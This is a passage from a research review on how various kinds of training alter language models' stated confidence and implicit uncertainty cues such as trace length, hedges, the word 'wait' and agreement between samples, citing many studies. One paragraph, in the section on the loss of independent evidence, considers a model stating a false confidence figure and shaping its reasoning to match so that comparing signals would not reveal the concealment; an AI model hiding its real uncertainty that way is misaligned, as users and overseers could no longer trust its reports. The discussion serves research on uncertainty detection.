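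*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward and gives an approximate formula for a single small update. The update multiplies the probability of each whole response by e^(η × reward), where η is the step size. Suppose half of a model's samples give the right answer, and every sample states 90% confidence. Right samples earn 0.99 and wrong ones −0.81. With an exaggerated step size of 0.5, the share of right samples rises from 50% to 71%. Agreement between samples also rises, even though the reward scores each sample separately.

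The calibration term can also affect the answers. In theory it doesn't reduce accuracy, because the best possible response still gives the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found only a small difference on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The model got 62.1% of answers right, compared with 63.0% after accuracy-only reinforcement learning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found larger reductions in accuracy on mathematics problems, with 54.8% instead of 56.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 52.1% instead of 59.5% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

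### Where training changes the model

Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence for the second premise. Training lowered their model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a separate evaluation on five sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

Guo and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the original and trained models at each position in a response. The probabilities changed most at the digits of the confidence figure and barely changed at the average reasoning token. But the hidden states at those digits kept nearly the same structure in every layer. They conclude that the model already had a weak internal signal of its confidence, and that training improved how the model expressed it.

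A response has far more reasoning tokens than confidence digits, so small changes to each reasoning token can add up. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues report that most of the total change fell on reasoning tokens. Small changes can also matter for the cues. If the probability of writing "wait" at the end of a sentence rises from 1% to 2%, the model writes twice as many of these markers, but the change is only about 0.004 nats by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Guo and colleagues use. If the probability that the confidence figure begins with a 9 falls from 90% to 10%, the change is about 1.76 nats, some 450 times as large. A map of where probabilities changed most can therefore miss a substantial change in how often a model hedges or corrects itself.

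Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write the marker "uncertain" during its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. This training changed the hidden states in the later layers much more. A system that looked up facts when the marker appeared and a small probe confirmed the need caught 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% before training.

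The survival argument does not apply to this marker, because the reward depends directly on what the model writes in its trace. The marker is also closer to stated confidence than to an implicit cue, since the model is instructed to use it when unsure. It could replace ordinary hedges such as "maybe" or appear alongside them.

Sometimes the reward hardly changes even the stated figure. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 5% of the confidence figures that three models gave before such training were below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model produces, so it rarely reinforces low ones. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1%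 lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Lee and Lee had better results with the same model and reward. Training raised the AUROC of the model's stated confidence on mathematics from 0.51 to 0.76. The two studies used different training problems and tests, which may explain the difference. Where training leaves stated confidence almost constant, as Wang and colleagues found, length and agreement may remain the better guides to which answers are wrong.

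### Longer answers after training on confidence labels

The third premise fails most clearly in an experiment that used no reward. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each problem, they sampled ten answers and used the share that were right as the confidence label. They then trained the model to predict the tokens of the confidence statement, without scoring the reasoning or the answer.

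Training on stated confidence also changed how the model reasoned. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average response to new GSM8K problems grew from 227 to 289 tokens, and the share of responses with self-checks such as "let me double-check" rose from under 1.5% to 20%. Responses with the lowest stated confidence were nearly five times as long as the original model's average and contained many self-checks, while those with high confidence were shorter and more direct. On MATH-500, which the training did not include, average length rose from 417 to 559 tokens and accuracy from 41% to 57%.

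A control run suggests that the content of the confidence labels caused most of the 62-token increase in response length. When Jang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the average GSM8K response was 49 tokens shorter than with the correct labels, so about four-fifths of the increase depended on labels that matched the model's real success rate.

Training on a few tokens can affect the rest of a response because the same weights produce all of it. The labels may have strengthened the model's internal estimate of its chance of success, which then influenced both its stated confidence and its reasoning. Two other results fit this explanation. The trained model's stated confidence was about as well calibrated before reasoning as after it. In the steering experiments by Cheng and colleagues, pushing a model's hidden state towards low confidence also made its reasoning traces longer.

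The fivefold difference probably overstates the effect. It compares the lowest-confidence answers with the original model's average over all problems, and the original model may also have written more on the hard ones. Jang and colleagues report that some low-confidence responses fell into long, repetitive loops, and a few of these could raise the average considerably. The lowest-confidence group may also have been small. In a related test, where the model gave its confidence before reasoning, it stated 0% on only 16 of about 1,320 problems.

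Length changed with training, and afterwards it varied with the stated confidence. Jang and colleagues compare averages and do not give an AUROC for length, so their results do not establish whether it became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

This result is compatible with the small changes that Guo and colleagues found at reasoning tokens. They measured next-token probabilities on factual questions, while this result comes from whole responses to mathematics problems, where small changes can add up more. ReDoubt, a method described by Wang and colleagues, first trains a model for accuracy and then tunes only its confidence. It seems well suited to preserving the cues, but the experiment by Jang and colleagues shows that the reasoning can change even when it is left out of the training target.

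Damani and colleagues also report response lengths, but they compare their trained model with one trained only for accuracy:

| Questions and prompt | Calibration reward | Accuracy-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, with an analysis of uncertainty | 249 tokens | 224 tokens |
| HotpotQA, without it | 113 tokens | 92 tokens |
| Six other question sets, with it | 300 tokens | 221 tokens |
| Six other question sets, without it | 179 tokens | 142 tokens |

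The calibration reward made responses 11% to 36% longer under the same prompt. Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence figure usually lengthened them more. Anyone using length as a cue in such a model should therefore count only the tokens before the answer, because the requested analysis also adds text.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 4B on the same answers, one with correct confidence labels and one with the labels shuffled. On a multiple-choice test that the training did not cover, the first copy gave short answers, while the second mostly wrote long explanations. The labels therefore affected the form of the response as well as the stated confidence.

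### Confidence figures that follow agreement

Training might instead leave a cue intact but bring stated confidence into line with it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on held-out topics averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the figures the models stated before training.

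Yax and colleagues then tested whether the predictions also followed output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option:

Consistency = 1 − entropy / ln(number of options)

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 91% and each of the others 3%. Its consistency is about 0.71 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy, defined here as the probability it gives the right option, is 0.91 if the favoured option is right and 0.03 if it is wrong. A prediction of accuracy that follows consistency would be much too high when the favoured option is wrong.

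When Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions and tested it on other medical topics, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across models and question sets, predictions followed accuracy more closely near the training data and consistency more closely further away. The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects. They learned to predict their actual accuracy later, and only for questions close to the training data.

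On unfamiliar questions, then, a trained model's stated confidence may tell a user little more than sampling the answer repeatedly would. Like agreement between samples, it can also be high when the answer is wrong. The trained models strongly overestimated their accuracy on many questions where they consistently chose a wrong option.

The study provides limited evidence about stated confidence, because Yax and colleagues read the trained confidence figure from a probe and the models never wrote it out. They also measured consistency only in the original models, because the fine-tuned ones could no longer answer questions. The study therefore cannot show whether fine-tuning changes consistency.

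Some researchers deliberately train models to state confidence that reflects how often their sampled answers agree. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* reports results for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers sampled each training question repeatedly, measured agreement, and used the typical accuracy at that level of agreement as the label. On GSM8K, training GPT-4.1 mini on these labels raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.76 and cut its calibration error from 0.75 to 0.04. When they used raw agreement as the label, the AUROC was similar but the calibration error was 0.37, because agreement overstated accuracy and the model learned to do the same.

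The labels also taught the model to give its most common answer to each question. As well as changing the model's stated confidence, this could make its answers agree more often, whether or not the common answer was right.

Cacioli and Jang et al. both describe their labels as based on self-consistency, but they count how many samples are correct, which requires an answer key. A wrong answer that the model repeats every time can therefore get a low label, whereas labels based on agreement between samples would give it a high one.

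Cacioli's experiment shows why the low labels matter. The planned run used only questions where the most common answer was right, so nearly all the labels were high, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. An exploratory run without this filter raised the AUROC to 0.774. But this run also trained the model on its own wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the model's answers had changed too.

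### Confidence figures that follow hidden states

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took their confidence labels from an internal signal. They trained a probe on the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer to predict whether the answer was correct. Then they replaced the confidence figures in the model's traces with the probe's scores and trained the corresponding base model on the edited traces.

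Training raised the AUROC of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA from 0.825 to 0.928. On three other sets of factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783, and the calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Training on answer frequency, a form of agreement, gave a smaller improvement on those three sets, with an AUROC of 0.753 and a calibration error of 0.236.

Each trained model copied the errors of its source. On the 13.4% of questions where the probe's score was far above the answer frequency, answer frequency underestimated accuracy by 0.38, and the model trained on it made the same mistake. Neither source solved the problem of self-consistent errors. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every option order, average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every source Xi and colleagues tried.

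They also compared their model with one trained by ConfTuner, which scores only the final confidence figure. About 22% of responses also stated a confidence within the reasoning. Among these, the two figures differed by more than 20 percentage points in 0.5% of responses from the original model and 28.0% after ConfTuner training.

This supports the second premise, since training appears to have changed the final figure while leaving many earlier ones unchanged. Xi and colleagues treat the mismatch as a fault, and two conflicting figures may well confuse a reader. But the earlier figure may still provide separate evidence for someone checking the final one.

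Their own method removes most of this mismatch, leaving it in only 0.1% of responses. They changed the figures within the traces to match the new final figure and used another model to reject traces whose wording did not fit it. A trace with "definitely true" next to a figure of 35%, for example, would not enter the training set. The model therefore learns the hedges in training along with the figure, so a user can no longer treat them as an independent check on it.

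Lee and Lee build a similar link into the reward. Their model states one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. If the answer is right, the reward falls as the difference between the two figures grows. If the answer is wrong, high confidence in the reasoning brings an extra penalty. Once a model has learned to make the figures match, their agreement is weaker evidence that either is correct.

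### The loss of independent evidence

Combining two signals helps only to the extent that each contains information the other lacks. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and that high stated confidence and full agreement are each three times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If the signals are independent, an answer with both has 9 to 1 odds of being right, or a 90% chance. If training has made stated confidence a copy of agreement, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. A user who still counts them as separate evidence will trust the answer too much.

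The trained confidence figure can still be useful. It needs only one sample, whereas measuring agreement needs several, and it may rank answers better than the untrained figure combined with the implicit cues. On TriviaQA, Xi and colleagues combined the original Qwen3-14B's stated confidence with trace length, a count of hesitations and token probabilities. This gave an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.928 for the trained figure alone. But the user loses part of the benefit of checking a second signal, such as the large gain that Del and colleagues found from combining stated confidence with agreement.

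Whether a mismatch between the stated figure and the cue helps detect concealment depends on how training links the two. If the stated figure follows how often the model's answers agree, an honest model should rarely state high confidence and then change its answer, so a mismatch is more suspicious than it was before training. If the cue instead follows the stated figure, a model that states a false figure may also behave in a way that matches it, and comparing the two would not reveal the concealment. Selecting traces whose hedges fit the figure could have this effect. Both may instead follow the same internal estimate, as may have happened in the experiment by Jang and colleagues. A false figure would then leave the length of the trace unchanged, and the mismatch would still be visible.

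### Pressure to sound sure

Preference training rewards responses that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. If these judges prefer confident answers, the reward pushes the stated figure away from the model's real chance of being right. Suppose the judge adds a bonus of b × c to the calibration reward, where b is the strength of the preference. The expected reward becomes 2cp − c² + bc, which is highest at:

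c = p + b/2

With b = 0.2, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 70%. The bonus raises every stated figure by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%. This worsens calibration but mostly preserves the ranking of answers by confidence. Without the calibration term, nothing offsets the bonus, so the model does best by always stating 100%, and the figure carries no information.

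If a judge lowers the score for each "I think" in the final answer, training pushes the model to drop the phrase even when it is unsure. This pressure acts directly on an implicit cue, so the first premise of the survival argument fails. Trace length and agreement face less pressure if the judge sees only one final answer. If the judge also reads the trace, hedges and self-corrections there come under the same pressure as hedges in the answer. Training a model to sound sure could therefore widen the gap between its wording and its behaviour, whereas a calibration reward tends to narrow it.

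There is less evidence on this kind of training than on calibration rewards. Damani and colleagues cite work by Choshen and colleagues and by Leng and colleagues showing that well-calibrated models tended to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. They also cite Tian and colleagues, who found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback, which suggests that the damage is in the token probabilities. None of these findings concerns trace length or agreement.

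Training can also use a judge's reaction to improve calibration. Damani and colleagues describe a method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in which the reward depends on how confident a listener infers the speaking model to be. The listener can use the model's wording as well as any stated number, so this training may make hedges more informative. It also teaches the model to communicate its confidence through hedges, which makes them more like stated confidence.

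### What the before-and-after comparisons cover

The studies differ in whether they measured a cue at all, and in what they compared it with:

| Study | What it measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Response length and self-checks | The model before training |
| Guo and colleagues | Next-token probabilities and hidden states | The model before training |
| Xi and colleagues | Match between confidence in the trace and the final figure | The model before training |
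| Damani and colleagues | Response length | A model trained only for accuracy |
| Cacioli | Accuracy and form of the answers | The model before training, and one with shuffled labels |
| Yax and colleagues | Output consistency | No second measurement, since the trained models could not answer |

Only Jang and colleagues directly compare implicit cues before and after training on confidence alone, using small models and short problems. None of the comparisons in the table measures agreement between samples after training, although this is the cue that a trained model's stated confidence seems most likely to duplicate.

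To test this directly, researchers could sample several answers to each question before and after training, then compare the AUROC of length, hedges and agreement between answers to see whether each cue had become more or less informative. They could also check whether each cue still separates right answers from wrong ones among answers with the same stated confidence, which would show whether it adds information beyond that confidence. Training another copy of the model for the same number of steps on shuffled confidence labels would separate the effect of the labels from that of further training.

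## Training that changes the implicit cues themselves

Most training does not target confidence. Developers train models to get more answers right, to imitate good reasoning traces or to use fewer tokens. Each of these can change how long a model reasons, which words it uses and how often it repeats an answer, which can make these cues more or less informative about its uncertainty.

### Accuracy-only reinforcement learning

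Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, on mathematics problems with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO. They then tested it on their ten question sets. On average, trace length became a slightly better signal and stated confidence a worse one:

| Average AUROC | Before training | After GRPO | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.591 |
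| Stated confidence | 0.618 | 0.559 | 0.569 |

Stated confidence got worse on all ten question sets with both algorithms, so its decline is more certain than the gain for length. Much of that gain comes from TriviaQA, where the AUROC for length rose from 0.538 to 0.643 with GRPO and 0.683 with Dr. GRPO. Without TriviaQA, the average gain is about 0.02 for both algorithms. On FolkTexts, the set of prediction questions, length got worse with both. The runs were also short and used a single base model, so differences this small may not recur.

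Devic and colleagues used two algorithms because GRPO has a length bias that could by itself make a model write more when it is wrong. GRPO divides each response's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, by the length of the response. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.002 when the answer is 500 tokens long, but only −0.0005 when it is 2,000 tokens long. Training therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and rewards short right answers more per token than long ones.

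Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Length improved as a signal of uncertainty at least as much with this version, so the bias cannot be the whole explanation. The bias may still have affected the TriviaQA answers. After GRPO, wrong answers averaged 2,846 characters and right ones 795, but the medians were only 836 and 631. After Dr. GRPO, the averages were much closer (1,314 and 1,003), yet the AUROC was higher. A few extremely long wrong answers can greatly raise an average without helping to rank the rest.

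### Loss of calibration

Other studies report that accuracy-only training harms calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, with its reasoning mode off. On competition problems from AIME 2024, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These figures probably use the model's stated confidence, because the paper's token-based measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which would give a value near zero for a long answer.

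The reward may not be the only cause. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that GRPO quickly lengthens this model's responses in the same mode. Longer reasoning can raise confidence even without training. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets can increase small models' confidence more than their accuracy.

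Training can also make stated confidence less varied. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that after GRPO, stated confidence on programming problems clustered on a few values, which were the same for right and wrong answers. The same happened with two methods that explicitly train calibration.

Ma and colleagues explain the overconfidence with an argument that also bears on agreement between samples. The expected reward is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses, so a model that always writes the same correct response earns the maximum. They claim that every optimal model does this, but a model that splits its probability between two correct responses earns just as much. Still, the reward does nothing to preserve variety, and on a training problem with one right answer, an optimal model always gives that answer. If this consistency carries over to unfamiliar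 problems, the model will repeat wrong answers too, adding to the concentration of errors that Althoubi found with reasoning on. Ma and colleagues did not measure agreement, so this remains a prediction.

Training can also make internal signals worse. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tracked perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens it writes. As GRPO raised accuracy, perplexity became steadily worse at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. They show that GRPO in effect widens the average gap in log-probability between right and wrong responses, which doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose three pairs of one right and one wrong response each have a gap of +1, and training changes the gaps to +10, −1 and −1. The average gap rises from 1 to 2.67, but the right response now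 ranks higher in only one pair instead of three.

### Where "wait" comes from

Accounts of reasoning models often credit reinforcement learning with teaching them to write "wait" and reconsider. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, checked this by counting the word in open models at different stages of training, mostly on MATH-500 problems:

| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median per 1,000 tokens |
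|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 runs in the first row raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In one of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 10.8% (low partly because of the prompt format) to 91.4% but wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it. In such a model, the absence of "wait" is not evidence of confidence. The one fine-tuned model that rarely wrote "wait" began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, so a word list made for another model could miss its signs of uncertainty.

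Further training can make "wait" more or less common in a model that has inherited the word. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions, "wait" was nearly absent after the first stage of training. It appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after a middle stage that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning by OLMo-3's developers then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. Kou and colleagues ran a different GRPO recipe from the same base model, which lowered the rate slightly.

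Sampling temperature had an even larger effect. At 0.6 instead of 1.0, the trained OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the base model. A rule such as "distrust any trace with more than ten waits" could therefore fail even if only the settings changed.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether a model trained to write "Wait" would keep doing so after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of their GRPO recipe, the word did not occur in about three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

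The word "wait" also disappeared from finished responses when Kou and colleagues raised the length limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192. This suggests that training did not remove the word just by shortening responses. That explanation was possible in the first run, where nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses reached the limit without earning a reward.

### Testing what the word signals

A change in how often a model writes "wait" does not show whether the word has become a better sign of trouble. To measure that, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of a solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences. A marker after the error is a hit, and one after the correct version is a false alarm. Two measures from signal detection theory summarise the results:

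d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. The first measure, d′, shows how well the word separates errors from correct steps. The second, c, shows how readily the word appears: it is positive when the model uses the word sparingly and negative when it uses it freely. The table gives an invented example and the results for "wait" in OLMo-3:

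| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, before training | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Invented, after training | 95% | 25% | 2.32 | −0.49 |
| OLMo-3, base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| OLMo-3, after reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

In the invented example, the word separates errors from correct steps better after training, but each occurrence is weaker evidence of an error. If one step in ten contains an error, 57% of the word's occurrences follow an error before training and only 30% do afterwards, because most steps are correct and the false-alarm rate has risen fivefold.

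OLMo-3 did better. On the same assumption, the share of uses of "wait" that follow an error rises slightly, from 21% to 24%. The share of steps without "wait" that contain an error falls from 6.8% to 3.8%, so the word's absence becomes a better sign that a step is correct.

The main test counted any revision marker, including "hmm" and "actually". Its d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09, while c fell from 0.11 to −0.24. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the markers would instead lose their link to errors as they became more common. In the OLMo-3 models that were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, both measures changed much less.

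The test covers planted arithmetic slips, which are visible in the text. A model might react to such a slip without being any better at signalling doubt about a fact it has misremembered. Each series of OLMo-3 models also comes from a single training run.

Kou and colleagues warn against using a language model to count revisions. In a blind check of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, human raters found that the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over training. One model judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, although a second judge's labels agreed with the human raters. Studies that use a model to identify changes of mind, such as d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's, may need a similar check by human raters.

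### Learning to write without doubt

A model can also inherit a way of writing that doesn't suit what it knows. In self-distillation, one copy of a model sees the solution to a problem and acts as the teacher, while another copy learns to match the teacher's wording without seeing the solution. Kim and colleagues compared how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote with and without the full solution, on 100 problems that it found hard:

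| | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Average length | 13,054 tokens | 1,873 tokens |
| Doubt words such as "wait" and "maybe" | 182.5 | 8.8 |

The number of doubt words fell partly because responses got shorter, but the rate of doubt words also fell, from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens. The teacher has little to doubt because it can see the solution, but a student that copies its style will sound equally sure on problems it can't solve. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. After training on 800 correct responses written without the solution, its accuracy was 90.9%.

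The loss of accuracy suggests that the doubt words help the model reason, or at least accompany something that does. An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuned models on correct traces they had written when instructed to express no doubt. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. When Kim and colleagues directly penalised ten doubt words during GRPO, responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation.

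Self-distillation does not always remove doubt words. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports that they became more frequent under one self-distillation method and stayed stable under another. Under both methods, wrong responses contained more doubt words than correct ones, so the words were still a sign of error.

Training can make expressions of doubt more common without making them a better cue. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which covers 15,282 traces from 15 models, found that reasoning training increased both self-correction and acknowledgements of uncertainty. The acknowledgements often had either no link to whether the answer was right or a negative one. A negative link is useful because doubt should signal that an answer is more likely to be wrong, so the problem is the cases with no link.

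### Penalties on length

Long reasoning uses a lot of compute, so developers often add a length penalty to the reward. Length can still signal uncertainty after this training. If the penalty removes padding from the reasoning on easy questions, right and wrong answers may differ more in length than before.

A length penalty makes reasoning length a less useful sign of uncertainty when it discourages the extra reasoning that hard questions need. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on an easy question. On a hard one, it has a 60% chance of being right after 1,000 tokens and 80% after 4,000. If a right answer earns 1 point, the extra reasoning adds 0.20 to the expected reward. A penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.15, so the model scores higher on average by continuing. A penalty of 0.10 subtracts 0.30, so it scores higher by stopping. The model then uses 1,000 tokens on both questions,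 and the length no longer shows which was hard.

A length penalty may also most affect the words that seem to carry the signal. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* that many of the tokens where a model is least sure what to write next are connectors such as "therefore" and "thus". Training for accuracy encourages these tokens, while training for brevity penalises them. In *DeepCompress* (2025), a length penalty kept the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities low throughout training, while a length bonus raised it. If forking tokens explain why length predicts errors, as Devic and colleagues argue, length should be a weaker signal in a model that produces fewer of them. Neither *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* nor *DeepCompress* tests this.

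The closest direct evidence comes from Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*. During training, they sampled eight responses to each question and measured the correlation between length and correctness within each group, so the difficulty of the question cannot explain the result. The correlation was negative at first, meaning longer responses were more often wrong. It moved towards zero as training continued, under both kinds of length penalty they tried.

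Some of that change may come from the limit of 8,192 tokens per response during training. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME problems, so many early responses to hard questions probably hit the limit and counted as wrong. That alone would tie length to wrong answers, and the effect would fade as responses became shorter.

Shortening responses does not have to erase the correlation, however. Wang, Deng and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to the shortest correct response in each group, with no length penalty. They report that this kept the correlation more negative than the penalties did. With Qwen3-4B, this method and one of the penalties both brought the average response on mathematics problems to about 4,700 tokens, but accuracy was 71.3% with the method and 66.3% with the penalty. They do not report an AUROC for length, and length could still separate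 easy questions from hard ones even if the correlation within questions were weaker.

Length can also fall when training doesn't target it. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trained models only to predict their confidence at points during their reasoning, and the models used substantially fewer tokens at the same accuracy. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, training on confidence made responses longer, so whether length rises or falls depends on the method.

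### Shorter reasoning and less stable answers

Length penalties can change agreement between samples too. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three reasoning models to be brief on competition mathematics. They used three methods: a hard limit on length, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same question. They tested the models trained with a target length at three different targets, which gave 15 settings.

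They then tested how much a trace helped another model predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. After training, the traces helped less in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the answers became less predictable. In those 11 settings, agreement over ten samples fell by 1 to 9 percentage points.

The change varied by task. One task was to judge from a patient's records whether the patient had diabetes. Before training, OLMo-3 answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After training on a range of target lengths, and when the prompt set a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those with slightly raised glucose, and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Agreement fell from 99.4% to 83.5%. On a task about bank customers, Qwen3-4B's agreement rose from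 74.7% to between 83% and 85%.

These results need not conflict with the finding that length penalties keep entropy low, because low next-token entropy does not guarantee consistent final answers. A short trace can be predictable word by word and still stop before there is enough evidence to settle the answer. The tasks were also very different from the mathematics problems used in training.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not compare agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones, so the AUROC of agreement may have risen or fallen after training. Either way, the same level of agreement can indicate a different chance of being correct before and after training, so a user would have to reset any threshold.

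### Which cues are most exposed

Training pressure on reasoning traces, whether direct or indirect, can make them less revealing. No study has compared how quickly each cue loses its value under such pressure. The ranking below is an inference from how the cues work and from the results above, starting with the most exposed:

| Cue | Reason for its place |
|---|---|
| Hedges in the final answer | No later reasoning depends on them, and a judge who prefers confident answers can penalise them directly |
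| Hedges and self-corrections in the trace | Their frequency depends heavily on training data and recipe, but removing them can cost accuracy |
| Trace length, and response time with it | Developers often penalise it, but hard problems still need more steps |
| Answer instability | A single response does not show it, so most rewards can change it only indirectly |

The second and third places are close. Hedge counts largely follow length, as Althoubi found on MATH-500, so a penalty on tokens probably weakens both cues. The last place, answer instability, is the least certain. It may be the cue least exposed to deliberate pressure, since few developers reward or penalise agreement between samples on purpose. But accuracy-only training, which is very common, pushes samples towards the same answer, so the cue may still lose value.

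An experiment could test the ranking by training several copies of one reasoning model on the same problems, with a reward for correct answers. One copy would be the control, and each of the others would also receive one penalty: for hedges in the final answer, doubt words in the trace, the number of tokens, or disagreement with other samples. The experimenters could make the pressures comparable by setting each penalty to take the same share of the average reward at the start. At regular intervals during training, they would measure the AUROC of every cue on questions outside the training set.

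Training also changes which answers are wrong, which can shift an AUROC even if the model's signals of doubt are unchanged. The experimenters should therefore repeat the comparison on questions where accuracy stayed about the same. They would also need several runs of each kind, since the gains for length in Devic and colleagues' runs were only about 0.03.

If the ranking is right, hedges in the final answer should lose AUROC fastest and agreement slowest when each cue is penalised in training. Agreement's place at the bottom is the least certain part of the ranking, and the copy with no added penalty would test it. If agreement loses more AUROC in that copy than length or hedges do, it does not belong at the bottom.
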